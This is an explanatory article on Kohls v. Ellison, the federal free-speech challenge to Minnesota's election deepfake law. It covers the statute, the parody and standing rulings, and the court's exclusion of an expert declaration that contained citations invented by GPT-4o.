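# Kohls v. Ellison: the challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake law and the excluded Hancock declaration

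## The Minnesota law and the lawsuit against it

*Kohls v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes around election time. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video that depicts a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The plaintiffs are Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. They want the court to strike the law down as a violation of free speech.

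The trial court refused in January 2025 to block the law while the case continues, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that refusal in February 2026. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the Eighth Circuit has since declined to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., the owner of the social network X. The law remains in force, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

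### What the law forbids

The law is section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*. It uses the spelling "deep fake" and never mentions artificial intelligence. An item must meet both parts of the law's definition to count as a deep fake.

A video, film, sound recording, electronic image or photograph counts as a deepfake under the law only if it shows someone saying or doing something they did not, and is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. A prosecutor does not have to find anyone who was actually fooled, or prove that the maker meant to fool people.

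The other part requires that production was "substantially dependent upon technical means", rather than on another person's skill at impersonation, so the law doesn't cover a comedian imitating a politician's voice. When a state senator worried in a 2023 hearing about *Saturday Night Live* sketches, the bill's Senate sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, pointed him to this wording and told him the show's fans could "rest easy". Kohls and Franson (2024) recount that exchange and much of the bill's history in *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint*. The section has no exception for parody or satire. One version of the bill had such exceptions, but only for its provisions on pornographic deepfakes, and the legislature removed them before passage. The House also voted down an amendment that would have exempted most edited still images.

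Making a deep fake is not itself an offence under the section. The crime is disseminating one, or entering into an agreement to disseminate one, and it has four further elements:

- The person knows that the item is a deep fake, or acts with reckless disregard about whether it is (roughly, goes ahead despite an obvious risk that it is).
- The depicted individual has not consented.
- The person intends to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election.
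- The dissemination falls within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has started for a presidential primary or for a state or local primary or general election.

The intent element is broad because almost anyone who posts about a campaign hopes to influence the result. A flattering deepfake can meet it as easily as a hostile one, and the person depicted does not have to be a candidate. The law therefore distinguishes criminal posts from ordinary political ones mainly by how realistic they are.

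The usual maximum sentence is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. It rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the person intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 if the person violates the section within five years of an earlier conviction under it.

Separately from any prosecution, the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the depicted individual, or a candidate injured or likely to be injured by the deep fake may ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop its dissemination. They can sue before anything is posted if they reasonably believe someone is about to break the law.

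### The 2024 changes

The legislature passed the original law in May 2023 as part of a bill that also dealt with pornographic deepfakes. There were no votes against it in the House and one in the Senate. Franson voted for the bill and says she did so because of the sections on pornography. Neither sponsor could point to an election deepfake that had done harm in the United States. The House sponsor, Zack Stephenson, called the election section "prophylactic" and cited a fake video of Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender.

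A year later the legislature amended the section, this time largely along party lines, and Franson opposed the amendment. The new version took effect on July 1, 2024, and made three changes that matter to the case.

The 2023 text, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election*, had a single window, "within 90 days before an election". The current text replaces it with one window before conventions and another tied to absentee voting. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), described the new periods as additions to the old one, but the old one is no longer in the statute. The amendment extended the law to the months before conventions. Whether it also lengthened the period before a given general election depends on when absentee voting opens.

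The law also imposes political penalties. If a candidate for state or local office is convicted, the court must declare the nomination or office forfeit. A convicted person is also disqualified from being "appointed" to that office or to any other office for which the legislature may set qualifications. Kohls and Franson read this as a lifetime ban on holding state office, which may be its effect in practice, though the word "appointed" is narrower.

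Finally, the required mental state became harder to prove. Under the 2023 version, a careless sharer could be guilty if they "reasonably should know" the item was a deep fake. Now the state has to show knowledge or reckless disregard. In the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) overlooked this change when he wrote that the amendments altered only timing and penalties. The change makes little difference to these plaintiffs, who say they share AI-generated material knowingly.

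One smaller amendment protects broadcasters and cable systems when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deep fake. Another lets the people who can seek an injunction also seek other equitable relief.

There is no sign that the law has been amended since 2024. The history note in the 2025 edition of the statutes ends with that year's changes. Ballotpedia's *Minnesota enacts omnibus elections and campaign finance bills in 2026 session* (2026) counts no election-related bills enacted in 2025 and two in 2026, and mentions no deepfake provision in either bill. *2026 Regular Session Laws* (2026), by staff of the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission, lists a new ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people and an identity-theft amendment about forged digital likenesses, but nothing on section 609.771.

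### The parties and the posts

Kohls publishes conservative political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". When he sued, he had about 370,000 subscribers on YouTube and 120,000 followers on X, and he earned his living from the videos. He had no fixed home in Minnesota or anywhere else; according to the complaint, he was in Bali. Franson has sat in the Minnesota House since 2010 and was running for re-election in 2024. She follows Kohls and posts memes to a personal X account with nearly 15,000 followers.

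The plaintiffs sued Keith Ellison, the state attorney general, and Chad Larson, the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives. Both officials can enforce the law, but neither had threatened to enforce it against the plaintiffs. Larson told the court that he was not investigating anyone under the law.

The case centres on a video of just under two minutes that Kohls posted on July 26, 2024, in the style of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. Harris was then vice president and about to become the Democratic candidate for president. Over clips of Harris, a synthetic copy of her voice reads a script Kohls wrote. In the script, Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and a deep state puppet, and says that Joe Biden taught her to hide her "total incompetence". Kohls put the word PARODY in the title, and the YouTube page carried a notice that sound or visuals "were significantly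 edited or digitally generated".

Elon Musk, the owner of X, then posted the video on the site with the comment "This is amazing" and did not indicate that it was a parody or that software had generated the voice. His post drew more than 100 million views. On July 27 Franson reposted it, also without a label. California Governor Gavin Newsom replied publicly that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal, and within two months he signed two bills on the subject. Kohls sued over those as well.

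On August 9 Kohls posted a video of an imaginary phone call between Harris and Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and by then her running mate, in which the Harris voice says "we're both radical communists". This video had PARODY in its title and carried the same notice. The last item is a still image from the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, which Franson reposted on September 16. It shows Walz at a rally with his forearms flying off and a caption saying he waved too hard, and nobody in the case has suggested that a reasonable person would believe it.

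### The claims and the legal tests

Kohls and Franson sued on September 27, 2024, with three claims. Two rest on the free speech protections in the First Amendment and the Minnesota constitution. They argue that the law is invalid in general (a facial challenge) and that it is invalid as applied to their own speech (an as-applied challenge). Their third claim is that the law is too vague, because ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids and officials could therefore enforce it selectively. They direct this claim at nearly every operative phrase in the section, including the realism test and the words "disseminates a deep fake".

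The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, representing the plaintiffs, presents the law as a ban on AI-made satire. States United, which represented Ellison free of charge on appeal, presents the plaintiffs in its summary, *Kohls v. Ellison*, as claiming a right to share "clearly deceptive" deepfakes.

On October 11, 25 days before the election, the plaintiffs moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the lawsuit is still being decided. (Ellison's response included an expert declaration that turned out to cite articles that do not exist.) A plaintiff who wants such an order has to show four things:

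1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case in the end.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. The order would be in the public interest.

Failure on irreparable harm is enough to lose the motion, and Franson lost on that ground because she had waited so long to ask.

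A court must first decide whether the plaintiffs have standing. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone facing charges can show this easily enough. Kohls and Franson faced no charges under the Minnesota law, so they brought a pre-enforcement challenge, for which the Supreme Court has a more forgiving test. Plaintiffs can sue without first breaking the law if they intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and if they face a credible threat of prosecution for it. Kohls and Franson therefore had to argue that their own speech might well be criminal.

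### One video, with and without its label

The table uses the July 26 video to show how this works, comparing Kohls's labelled post with Franson's unlabelled repost. Most of the facts in it come from the complaint, which both of them swore to.

| Element | Kohls's post, July 26 | Franson's repost, July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered medium | Video | Same video |
| Technical means | Software imitated Harris's voice | Same video |
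| Dissemination | Posted online and viewed in Minnesota | Shared with about 14,700 followers |
| Mental state | He wrote the words himself | She knew Harris had not said them |
| Consent | None | None |
| Intent | To hurt Harris's electoral prospects | The same |
| Timing | 24 days before the Democratic convention opened | 23 days before |
| Realism | Disputed; the title and notice announce a parody | Disputed; nothing announces a parody |

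The timing row depends partly on the 2024 amendment. Kohls posted the video on July 26, 102 days before the general election, so a 90-day window counted back from that election would not have covered it that day. But the video stayed online and would have come within the window by early August.

The remaining requirement is realism, and whether the labelled post meets it depends on what the reasonable person is judging. If it is the video together with its title and notice, the viewer has been told it is a parody, and the post falls outside the definition. Both courts read the law that way. But the definition covers a recording or an image and contains no rule about labels, so someone who judged the recording alone would have to treat Kohls and Franson alike. Kohls's label was also easy to lose, since Musk shared the video with a far larger audience without it.

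Viewers of the repost can recognise the joke only from its content. The state's lawyers argued that the script is too implausible for any reasonable person to believe, and it is hard to imagine a candidate reading those lines in her own advertisement. But the voice is a good imitation, and Kohls used genuine clips of Harris, including one in which she mistakenly spoke of an alliance with the "Republic of North Korea". A viewer who recognised those clips might trust the rest of the video.

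The plaintiffs' evidence that the video could fool people is mostly critics' reactions to it. Newsom called it a misleading deepfake. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said that leaving it unlabelled would break X's rules, and Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, predicted that most people would believe it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three plainly knew that the voice was fake and were worried about other viewers. Kohls and Franson name nobody who thought the video was real.

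Each side also made an argument that would seem to suit the other. The officials defending the law argued that the unlabelled video would fool no reasonable person, so the law did not cover it. The plaintiffs, who think the satire is obvious to many viewers, had to argue that a reasonable person might believe it, because otherwise they had nothing to sue over.

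## The expert declaration with invented citations

Ellison's lawyers argued that no reasonable person would believe the Harris video. But to defend the law, they needed to show that people do believe deepfakes and that counterspeech (replies that rebut or correct a falsehood) does not undo the harm. A criminal ban on political speech is hard to justify if counterspeech is enough.

On November 1, 2024, the defendants filed declarations from two professors who study misinformation, along with their response to the injunction motion. A declaration is a written statement of evidence that the witness signs under penalty of perjury.

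Jevin West, who directs the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, explained how deepfake technology works and how it affects viewers and public debate. Ellison's lawyers cited him to argue that a reply is unlikely to reach everyone a deepfake has influenced. The plaintiffs answered that this is true of replies to any falsehood.

Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford and founding director of its Social Media Lab, wrote about the psychology of deepfakes, arguing that they make misinformation more persuasive and get past ordinary fact-checking. His 12-page declaration had 15 citations, and he charged $600 an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). Two of the articles he cited do not exist.

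### How the problem came to light

In paragraph 21 of the declaration, Hancock wrote that one study had found people who know about deepfakes may still struggle to tell real content from fake. He cited "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", by Hwang, Zhang and Wang, in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* for 2023. The journal is real, but the plaintiffs' lawyers found unrelated articles on the pages he cited. The citation's digital object identifier, a permanent link to an academic article, led to an error page. The lawyers searched Google, Bing and Google Scholar for the article and found nothing.

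On November 15 the plaintiffs asked the court to exclude the declaration. Their motion's passage about fabrication concerned only this article. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who blogs on the *Reason* website, then checked the other sources. On November 19 he reported in *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* that he couldn't find a second one either, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity: Cognitive Processes Behind Misinformation Acceptance", supposedly by De keersmaecker and Roets in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Hancock had cited it in paragraph 19, where he wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation because video engages several senses at once.

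A quick web search might not have exposed the second reference as invented. Volokh recounted in Reason's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) that when a colleague typed it into Google, the AI-written summary above the search results seemed to treat the article as real.

Hancock later admitted a third error, the wrong list of authors for a real study. This ordinary mistake played little part in the dispute.

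### How the references got into the declaration

Hancock explained himself in a second declaration on November 27. Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, reproduced long passages of it in Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*. By Hancock's account, it happened like this:

1. He searched the literature with Google Scholar and GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and outlined his main points in Microsoft Word.
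2. Where a point needed a source, he typed "[cite]" as a reminder to add it later.
3. He pasted his bullet points for paragraphs 19 and 21 into GPT-4o and asked for a short paragraph on each. The reminders were still in the text.
4. GPT-4o generated paragraphs with complete but invented references in place of the reminders.
5. He pasted the paragraphs back into Word and edited the declaration. With the reminders gone, nothing prompted him to add the sources he had meant to cite.

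Reference software might also have caught the error. Hancock normally uses it to validate the citations in his academic articles, but he did not use it for the declaration.

Hancock said he knew both of the intended sources well and had co-written one of them, but his expertise didn't help him notice the false citations. The Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, concluded from this in *Why you must verify AI generated content in your expert report* that experts should not assume they will spot errors by eye because the material is in their own field.

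Hancock's account is plausible, but part of it is a reconstruction. He wrote that he could not remember his exact prompts and offered what he thought he "would have written". The plaintiffs pointed out that ChatGPT keeps a history of past sessions and asked Ellison's office to make sure Hancock preserved his. The office replied that it had passed the request to Hancock's own lawyer. The judge later accepted Hancock's explanation without mentioning the ChatGPT history.

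The reconstructed prompts also suggest that GPT-4o may have supplied some of the text as well as the references. For paragraph 21, Hancock recalled a bullet point about people who cannot tell real from fake "even after deepfake is revealed". The finished paragraph was about people who have heard that deepfakes exist, which is a different and weaker warning. In paragraph 19, the phrase "illusion of authenticity" appears in Hancock's sentence and in the title of the invented article, but not in the bullet points he recalled. He may have written the phrase himself and left it out of his reconstruction, but it seems at least as likely that some generated prose remained after his editing.

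### The fight over a corrected version

Ellison's office said it had relied on Hancock to find the literature and had not known that the declaration contained citations invented by AI. On November 27 it asked to file a corrected declaration. The filing deadline had passed on November 1, so the office had to show "excusable neglect", which depends on the harm to the other side, the length of the delay and the reasons for it, and good faith. It argued that the correction would not change the declaration's substance. Hancock wrote that he regretted the confusion but stood "firmly behind all of the substantive points", as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024) reported.

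The plaintiffs set out their objections on December 4 in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024). They complained that the state had taken 12 days to respond to the evidence of fabrication and still had not withdrawn the original declaration. They also doubted Hancock's claim that he had edited the text "extensively", since he had failed to notice that it cited two articles in his own field that he could never have read. Hancock knew the risk, having said in an interview at Stanford in February 2023 that language models could "make stuff up" and that it took a lot of work to get something good out of them.

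The plaintiffs' best argument was about the replacement source for paragraph 19, an editorial Hancock had written with Jeremy Bailenson in 2021. They quoted a passage reporting that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The editorial then suggests that deepfakes have "the potential" to deceive people more than words do, but Hancock's declaration had stated as fact that they are more deceptive.

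The detection studies do not contradict Hancock, since people can be equally bad at catching liars in every medium and still trust video more. But a suggestion that deepfakes may have a greater effect is weaker support than a study that measured that effect. The correction would therefore have mattered to the substance, at least in this paragraph, because a reader could have checked the real source and seen how tentative it was.

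On December 13, in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024), the plaintiffs described the whole declaration as "drafted by ChatGPT". They said ChatGPT is not an expert and nobody had tried to qualify it as one. This went beyond Hancock's admission that he sometimes gave GPT-4o his own bullet points and used its answers as draft text, which he then edited. By then Ellison's office had conceded that it would not object to the exclusion of the original declaration if the court refused the corrected version.

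### Which test applied

The plaintiffs wanted both experts to face the full test for expert evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to be qualified, to offer something that helps the court, and to reach opinions by reliable methods from sufficient facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court required trial judges to check that such evidence is relevant and reliable before admitting it. Lawyers therefore call a request to exclude an expert a *Daubert* motion.

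Ellison's lawyers replied that the test does not apply to a preliminary injunction, which a court often has to decide quickly and on incomplete evidence. The plaintiffs answered that Rule 1101 lists the proceedings exempt from the rules of evidence, such as grand juries and extradition hearings, and that preliminary injunctions are not on the list.

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota heard the motions on December 17 and ruled on January 10, 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She declined to apply the full test for admitting expert testimony. She relied on a 1981 Supreme Court remark that injunction procedures are less formal than a trial, and on several trial-court decisions that had relaxed the rules of evidence or set them aside at this stage. She did not discuss Rule 1101. She considered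 each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility", using the *Daubert* cases as a guide.

### Why West's declaration survived

The plaintiffs had accepted most of West's declaration as background. In their December brief they objected only to its last paragraph, where he concluded that counterspeech was not enough. They argued that he had no method for reaching this opinion, that it was a legal conclusion, and that it contradicted a book he had co-written in 2020.

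Provinzino rejected all of this. She wrote that, even under the full test, an expert may educate a court about general principles without applying a method to the facts of the case. She treated the last paragraph as background too. On the second objection, she distinguished the legal standard from the facts that bear on it. An expert may give an opinion on whether counterspeech works against deepfakes, because that is a factual question, but the judge decides whether the law meets the First Amendment standard.

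The plaintiffs had quoted West and his co-author as saying in the book that regulating misinformation conflicts with the First Amendment. Provinzino found that, in the same paragraph, they had also said democracy's need for an informed public could justify regulating social media. She called the plaintiffs' excerpt "selective quotation" and added that West could reasonably have changed his mind after four years of rapid technological change.

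West had addressed many of the same points as Hancock, so the ruling on West let the state keep its evidence that counterspeech is insufficient, even without Hancock's declaration. Provinzino drew on West's declaration in her injunction ruling the same day.

### Why an innocent mistake was enough

Provinzino did not think Hancock had cited the fake articles on purpose. She called his explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible", accepted that he was qualified, and was willing to assume that his statements about deepfakes were accurate. She excluded his testimony anyway, because his citation of invented sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

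The judge excluded the declaration mainly because Hancock had made it under penalty of perjury, which is supposed to make witnesses careful and gives the court a reason to trust what they write. She found it "particularly troubling" that he had taken less care over it than he normally takes over an academic article. Fake sources also waste the time of the court and the other side. Other courts had punished lawyers for citing invented cases, and she saw no reason to be more lenient with an expert.

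Replacing the two bad footnotes could not help the state because Provinzino had lost confidence in the witness. She therefore excluded his testimony as a whole and denied the request to correct it as moot. She never decided whether the state's neglect was excusable, or whether the replacement sources supported his claims.

That is a severe result for two bad references out of 15, especially when the witness admitted the error. There is a good argument for it all the same. A judge usually can't read every article an expert cites, and has to assume that the expert has. Masnick, who knows and likes Hancock, believed his explanation and still thought the conduct "completely unacceptable" in a court filing. (Masnick also thinks the Minnesota law is unconstitutional.)

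### The advice to lawyers

Provinzino accepted that Ellison's lawyers had not known about the fake citations, and she thanked them for their candour. She reminded them that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers personally responsible for what they file and requires them to make a reasonable inquiry beforehand. She suggested that this inquiry "may now require" lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and how they checked the results.

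It was only a suggestion. She did not find that the state's lawyers had broken Rule 11, and her ruling did not depend on it. But lawyers have taken it seriously. The law firm Greenberg Traurig highlighted it in *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), and the Expert Witness Institute gives similar advice to those who instruct experts. Before the ruling, another law firm, Dechert (2024), had gone further and warned lawyers to be wary of letting experts use AI to draft any part of their testimony.

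Provinzino wrote that she did not fault Hancock for using AI in research and that it could change legal practice for the better.

### A narrow exclusion

The order applied only to the injunction motion. Provinzino did not fine or otherwise sanction Hancock or the lawyers, and she did not bar him from testifying later in the case, though any attempt to call him again would presumably have to address her finding about his credibility.

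Excluding the declaration did not affect the outcome of the injunction motion. Provinzino denied the motion the same day because Franson had not shown irreparable harm. The experts' evidence was about whether the law violates the First Amendment, and in a footnote to the ruling she described the state's expert opinions as "largely irrelevant" to her decision.

Hancock seems to have said nothing more in public. He did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment after the ruling, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). He also had not answered several emails from The College Fix, according to its article *Experts weigh in on 'misinformation' scholar who used fake AI citations*. No statement from Stanford about the ruling has surfaced, nor has any report of a later challenge to his testimony in another case.

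### Experts in later cases

Courts have since dealt with other experts whose citations came from AI, and the consequences have varied. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, the two sides disputed in 2025 how large a sample of prompts and model outputs the court should require, and both submitted expert declarations. The judge struck only part of the declaration by the expert for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, because of an AI error in part of a citation (Volokh, 2025).

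The consequences were much worse for the plaintiff in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, in federal court in Tacoma, Washington. In July 2026 the court sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations across at least five filings. On August 18 it excluded an expert's report because of its invented academic citations. The defendant had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Without the expert, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed the claims for good. The Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* describes the rulings.

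The Tacoma court wrote that the expert's invented citations "shatter … his credibility with this Court". Those words are Provinzino's, so the court was almost certainly quoting her order or a decision that had borrowed from it, though the bar association's article does not give the source. The Tacoma court found the expert's opinions unreliable under Rule 702 itself, whereas Provinzino had used a looser review suited to an early motion.

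The errors also had a different cause in Tacoma, where the lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools she said she did not know how to use. The experts apparently never checked the citations. Provinzino's advice to question the witness relies on the lawyer to catch the mistake, but in Tacoma the lawyer had helped make it.

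## Why the courts refused to block the law: the January 2025 ruling and the Eighth Circuit appeal

Provinzino denied the injunction without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. She held that Kohls had no standing because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. Franson had standing but had waited too long to ask for an injunction. On February 9, 2026, Chief Judge Steven Colloton and Judges James Loken and Duane Benton of the Eighth Circuit upheld both conclusions.

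Appeals judges decide standing afresh, but they overturn the denial of a preliminary injunction only if the trial judge abused her discretion. The panel could therefore uphold Provinzino's view of the delay without deciding that it would have taken the same view.

### Kohls and the parody label

In her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Provinzino began with the Supreme Court's description of parody as speech that nobody could reasonably take to state actual facts about a person. The Minnesota law covers only material that a reasonable person would believe, so she reasoned that it does not cover parody, even though it has no written exception for it. Kohls had labelled both Harris videos as parody, and he regularly labelled others too. In her view, no reasonable person would believe them, so he was not at risk under the law.

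Colloton briefly agreed and then rejected two other arguments. Kohls said he also posted videos without labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He also said the law would deter other people from sharing his work, which would reduce his income. A plaintiff can rely on other people's reactions only if they are predictable, and Kohls did not identify anyone who had not shared his work because of the law or any income he had lost. X users had reposted the July video more than 240,000 times.

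That number is weak evidence about Minnesota, since most of those users presumably lived elsewhere and had never heard of the law. Franson had also sworn that other Republicans had "tamped down" their social media posts because of the law. But her statement was second-hand and did not concern Kohls's videos, and at this stage Kohls had to make a "clear showing" that he was likely to establish standing.

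According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025), Kohls had reposted the July video on X several times without a disclaimer, including on July 30, 2024. His lawyers said they had not given this evidence to the trial court because the state had never argued that labels mattered. The state had instead cited Hancock's declaration to argue that requiring labels on deepfakes would not solve the problem. The explanation is understandable, but the complaint did not allege any unlabelled posts either, and an appeals court normally works from the evidence the trial judge had.

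### Arguably forbidden or actually forbidden

On March 9, 2026, the plaintiffs asked all the active judges of the Eighth Circuit to reconsider the decision. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objected that the panel had used the wrong test for Kohls. The Supreme Court's test for pre-enforcement challenges, from *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), requires only that the law arguably forbid the planned speech, but Colloton had decided what the law actually forbids. The difference matters because a prosecutor can charge people, or frighten them into silence, under a reading that a court later rejects.

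Some of the confusion comes from the Supreme Court's own wording. The sentence Colloton quoted from *Susan B. Anthony List* refers to conduct "arguably affected with a constitutional interest, but proscribed by a statute". Read literally, it requires an actual prohibition, but later in the same opinion the Court wrote "arguably proscribed". In *Christian Action League v. Freeman* (2022), an Eighth Circuit panel asked only whether the statute criminalised the plaintiff's plans, over Judge Lavenski Smith's dissent. By December 2025, the Minnesota trial judge in X Corp.'s suit found it "not entirely clear" which test the circuit used. The petition cited six other federal appeals courts that require only an arguable prohibition.

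The plaintiffs then offered such a reading. The word PARODY appeared in the title on the YouTube page, outside the video, and they argued that a title cannot make an imitation of Harris's voice any less realistic. Their opening brief also cited the bill's history. Stephenson, the House sponsor, had opposed the amendment on still images, giving the example of fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which he said many people would believe even if the maker meant them as a joke.

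On March 16, the Southeastern Legal Foundation and the Liberty Justice Center supported the petition in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The brief disclosed that one of its lawyers, James Dickey, had represented Kohls and Franson until he changed employers in 2025. The groups suspected that the panel had silently narrowed the law to avoid a constitutional problem. They argued that courts should do this, if at all, when deciding whether a law is valid, because doing it at the standing stage means the plaintiff never gets a ruling on that question.

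A good reply is that the statute's definition depends on belief as well as technical quality, and a title can change what a viewer believes. Provinzino also used the "arguably" test by name and found that Kohls failed it. Colloton approved her use of the same test for Franson.

On this point the petition is more convincing than the panel's opinion. The courts' reading is probably the better one, but the plaintiffs needed only a reasonable alternative, and it seems reasonable to judge the recording on its own.

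### Would the ruling protect a parodist in state court?

Two federal courts have said that Kohls's labelled videos are legal in Minnesota, but this gives him less protection than an injunction would. State courts have final authority over what a state law means, and a Minnesota judge hearing a prosecution would not have to follow the Eighth Circuit. Neither federal court barred Ellison or Larson from enforcing the law against Kohls. Other county attorneys were not parties to the case, nor were the candidates and depicted individuals who can sue under the law.

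A labelled parody is probably fairly safe. A state judge would likely take a published Eighth Circuit opinion seriously, and Ellison's office would find it awkward to prosecute Kohls after telling two courts that the law did not cover his videos. The plaintiffs also warned that the legislature could remove the protection for labelled parody, but this objection is weaker because Kohls could then challenge the amended law.

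The protection does not extend to people who share the video without the label, as Franson had.

### Franson's repost

Provinzino quickly ruled out the picture of Walz losing his arms, but she called the Harris video "a closer call". The state argued that the video's script was too implausible to fool anyone, but its own expert, West, had written that deepfakes are so plausibly realistic that "users often cannot tell whether they are real or not".

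Both courts relied on that sentence and on the reactions of Newsom and Klobuchar. Colloton added that there was no evidence that Kohls's videos were "clearly unrealistic". This was enough for Franson, who had to show only that the law arguably covered her repost. It is weak support for a finding that the video would deceive people, because West was describing deepfakes in general and the two politicians knew that this one was fake.

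The plaintiffs complained that the courts had applied this evidence to Franson but not to Kohls. They argued that Newsom and the others were criticising the video itself, whoever posted it. Provinzino had taken the critics' comments to be about Musk's unlabelled post, which was in effect what Franson had shared.

Larson's statement that he was not investigating anyone did not help the state either. Provinzino disregarded it because Larson could change his mind, and he had shown neither an official policy against enforcing the law nor a long history of not enforcing it.

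A federal court can hear a case if one plaintiff has standing, so Franson's repost allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Because the case relied on her standing, the injunction depended on how quickly she had acted. Kohls might not have done better on the question of delay. In a footnote, Provinzino observed that he had challenged California's similar law on the day Newsom signed it but had not explained why he waited until October 2024 to challenge Minnesota's. On appeal, his lawyers said he had learned of the Minnesota law only while researching the California one.

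### Sixteen months or three

Franson's delay looks very different depending on when the count begins.

| Starting date | Event | Time until the motion of October 11, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, 2023 | Governor Walz signs the original law | 16 months and 15 days |
| August 1, 2023 | The original law takes effect | 14 months and 10 days |
| July 1, 2024 | The amendments take effect | 3 months and 10 days |
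| July 27, 2024 | Franson reposts the Harris video | 2 months and 14 days |

Both courts measured Franson's delay from May 2023. Provinzino reasoned that delay runs from when a plaintiff knows about the conduct she challenges. Franson had voted for the bill, and its definition of a deep fake had not changed since. The mental-state amendment, which Provinzino listed and Colloton overlooked, would not have helped Franson, because it made the crime harder to prove and so gave her no new reason to fear prosecution.

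The plaintiffs' argument that the legislator's injury became worse in July 2024 is harder to dismiss. Under the new penalties she could lose her office, so she had more to fear than when the law threatened only a fine and jail. The panel answered that she wanted to block the basic ban on sharing deep fakes, which dated from 2023. That was a fair answer to the motion she had filed, though it would have been a poor one if she had challenged only the forfeiture and disqualification provisions.

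Franson also said she had not understood how broad the law was until July 29, 2024, when she saw another legislator's warning about it on X. Provinzino replied that ignorance of the law is no excuse, especially for someone who voted for it.

At the December hearing, Franson's lawyer offered a different explanation, that the law had not yet applied because there were no elections in 2023. Provinzino ruled that he had raised this too late and that it was wrong, because Minnesota held state and local elections that year. On appeal, the plaintiffs narrowed the claim, saying that the only legislative contest had been a special election about 140 miles from Franson's home and that she did not share AI videos about local races. Colloton noted that her complaint described a habit of sharing videos of "real politicians" and did not limit this to national politicians.

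Part of Colloton's reasoning does not match the record well. He wrote that the trial court had found that Franson shared content arguably covered by the law "as early as 2021." Provinzino had noted only that she was sharing "fake memes" by then. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brief, the 2021 item was a picture of an imaginary Lego set depicting the attack on the U.S. Capitol with toy figures. No reasonable person would mistake that for real footage.

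Without the Lego picture, the courts had no post by Franson from before July 2024 that the law arguably covered. If she had sued in 2023, the state could have argued that she lacked standing, much as it did against Kohls. She could have answered with a sworn statement that she planned to share realistic videos during the next campaign, since a pre-enforcement challenge depends on what the plaintiff intends to do. It is uncertain whether a court would have accepted that statement without earlier examples.

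### Can delay defeat a free-speech claim?

The plaintiffs had support from the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), under which losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable injury. The Eighth Circuit had often reasoned from this that a plaintiff who is likely to win a free speech claim has already shown irreparable harm.

The courts relied on two later cases. In *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), a dispute over electoral districts, the Supreme Court required "reasonable diligence" from people seeking a preliminary injunction, even when they alleged First Amendment violations. In *Hotchkiss v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2024), a school district had excluded a man from board meetings, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction because he had waited 16 months to seek it. Colloton noted that *Elrod* had not involved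 a delay.

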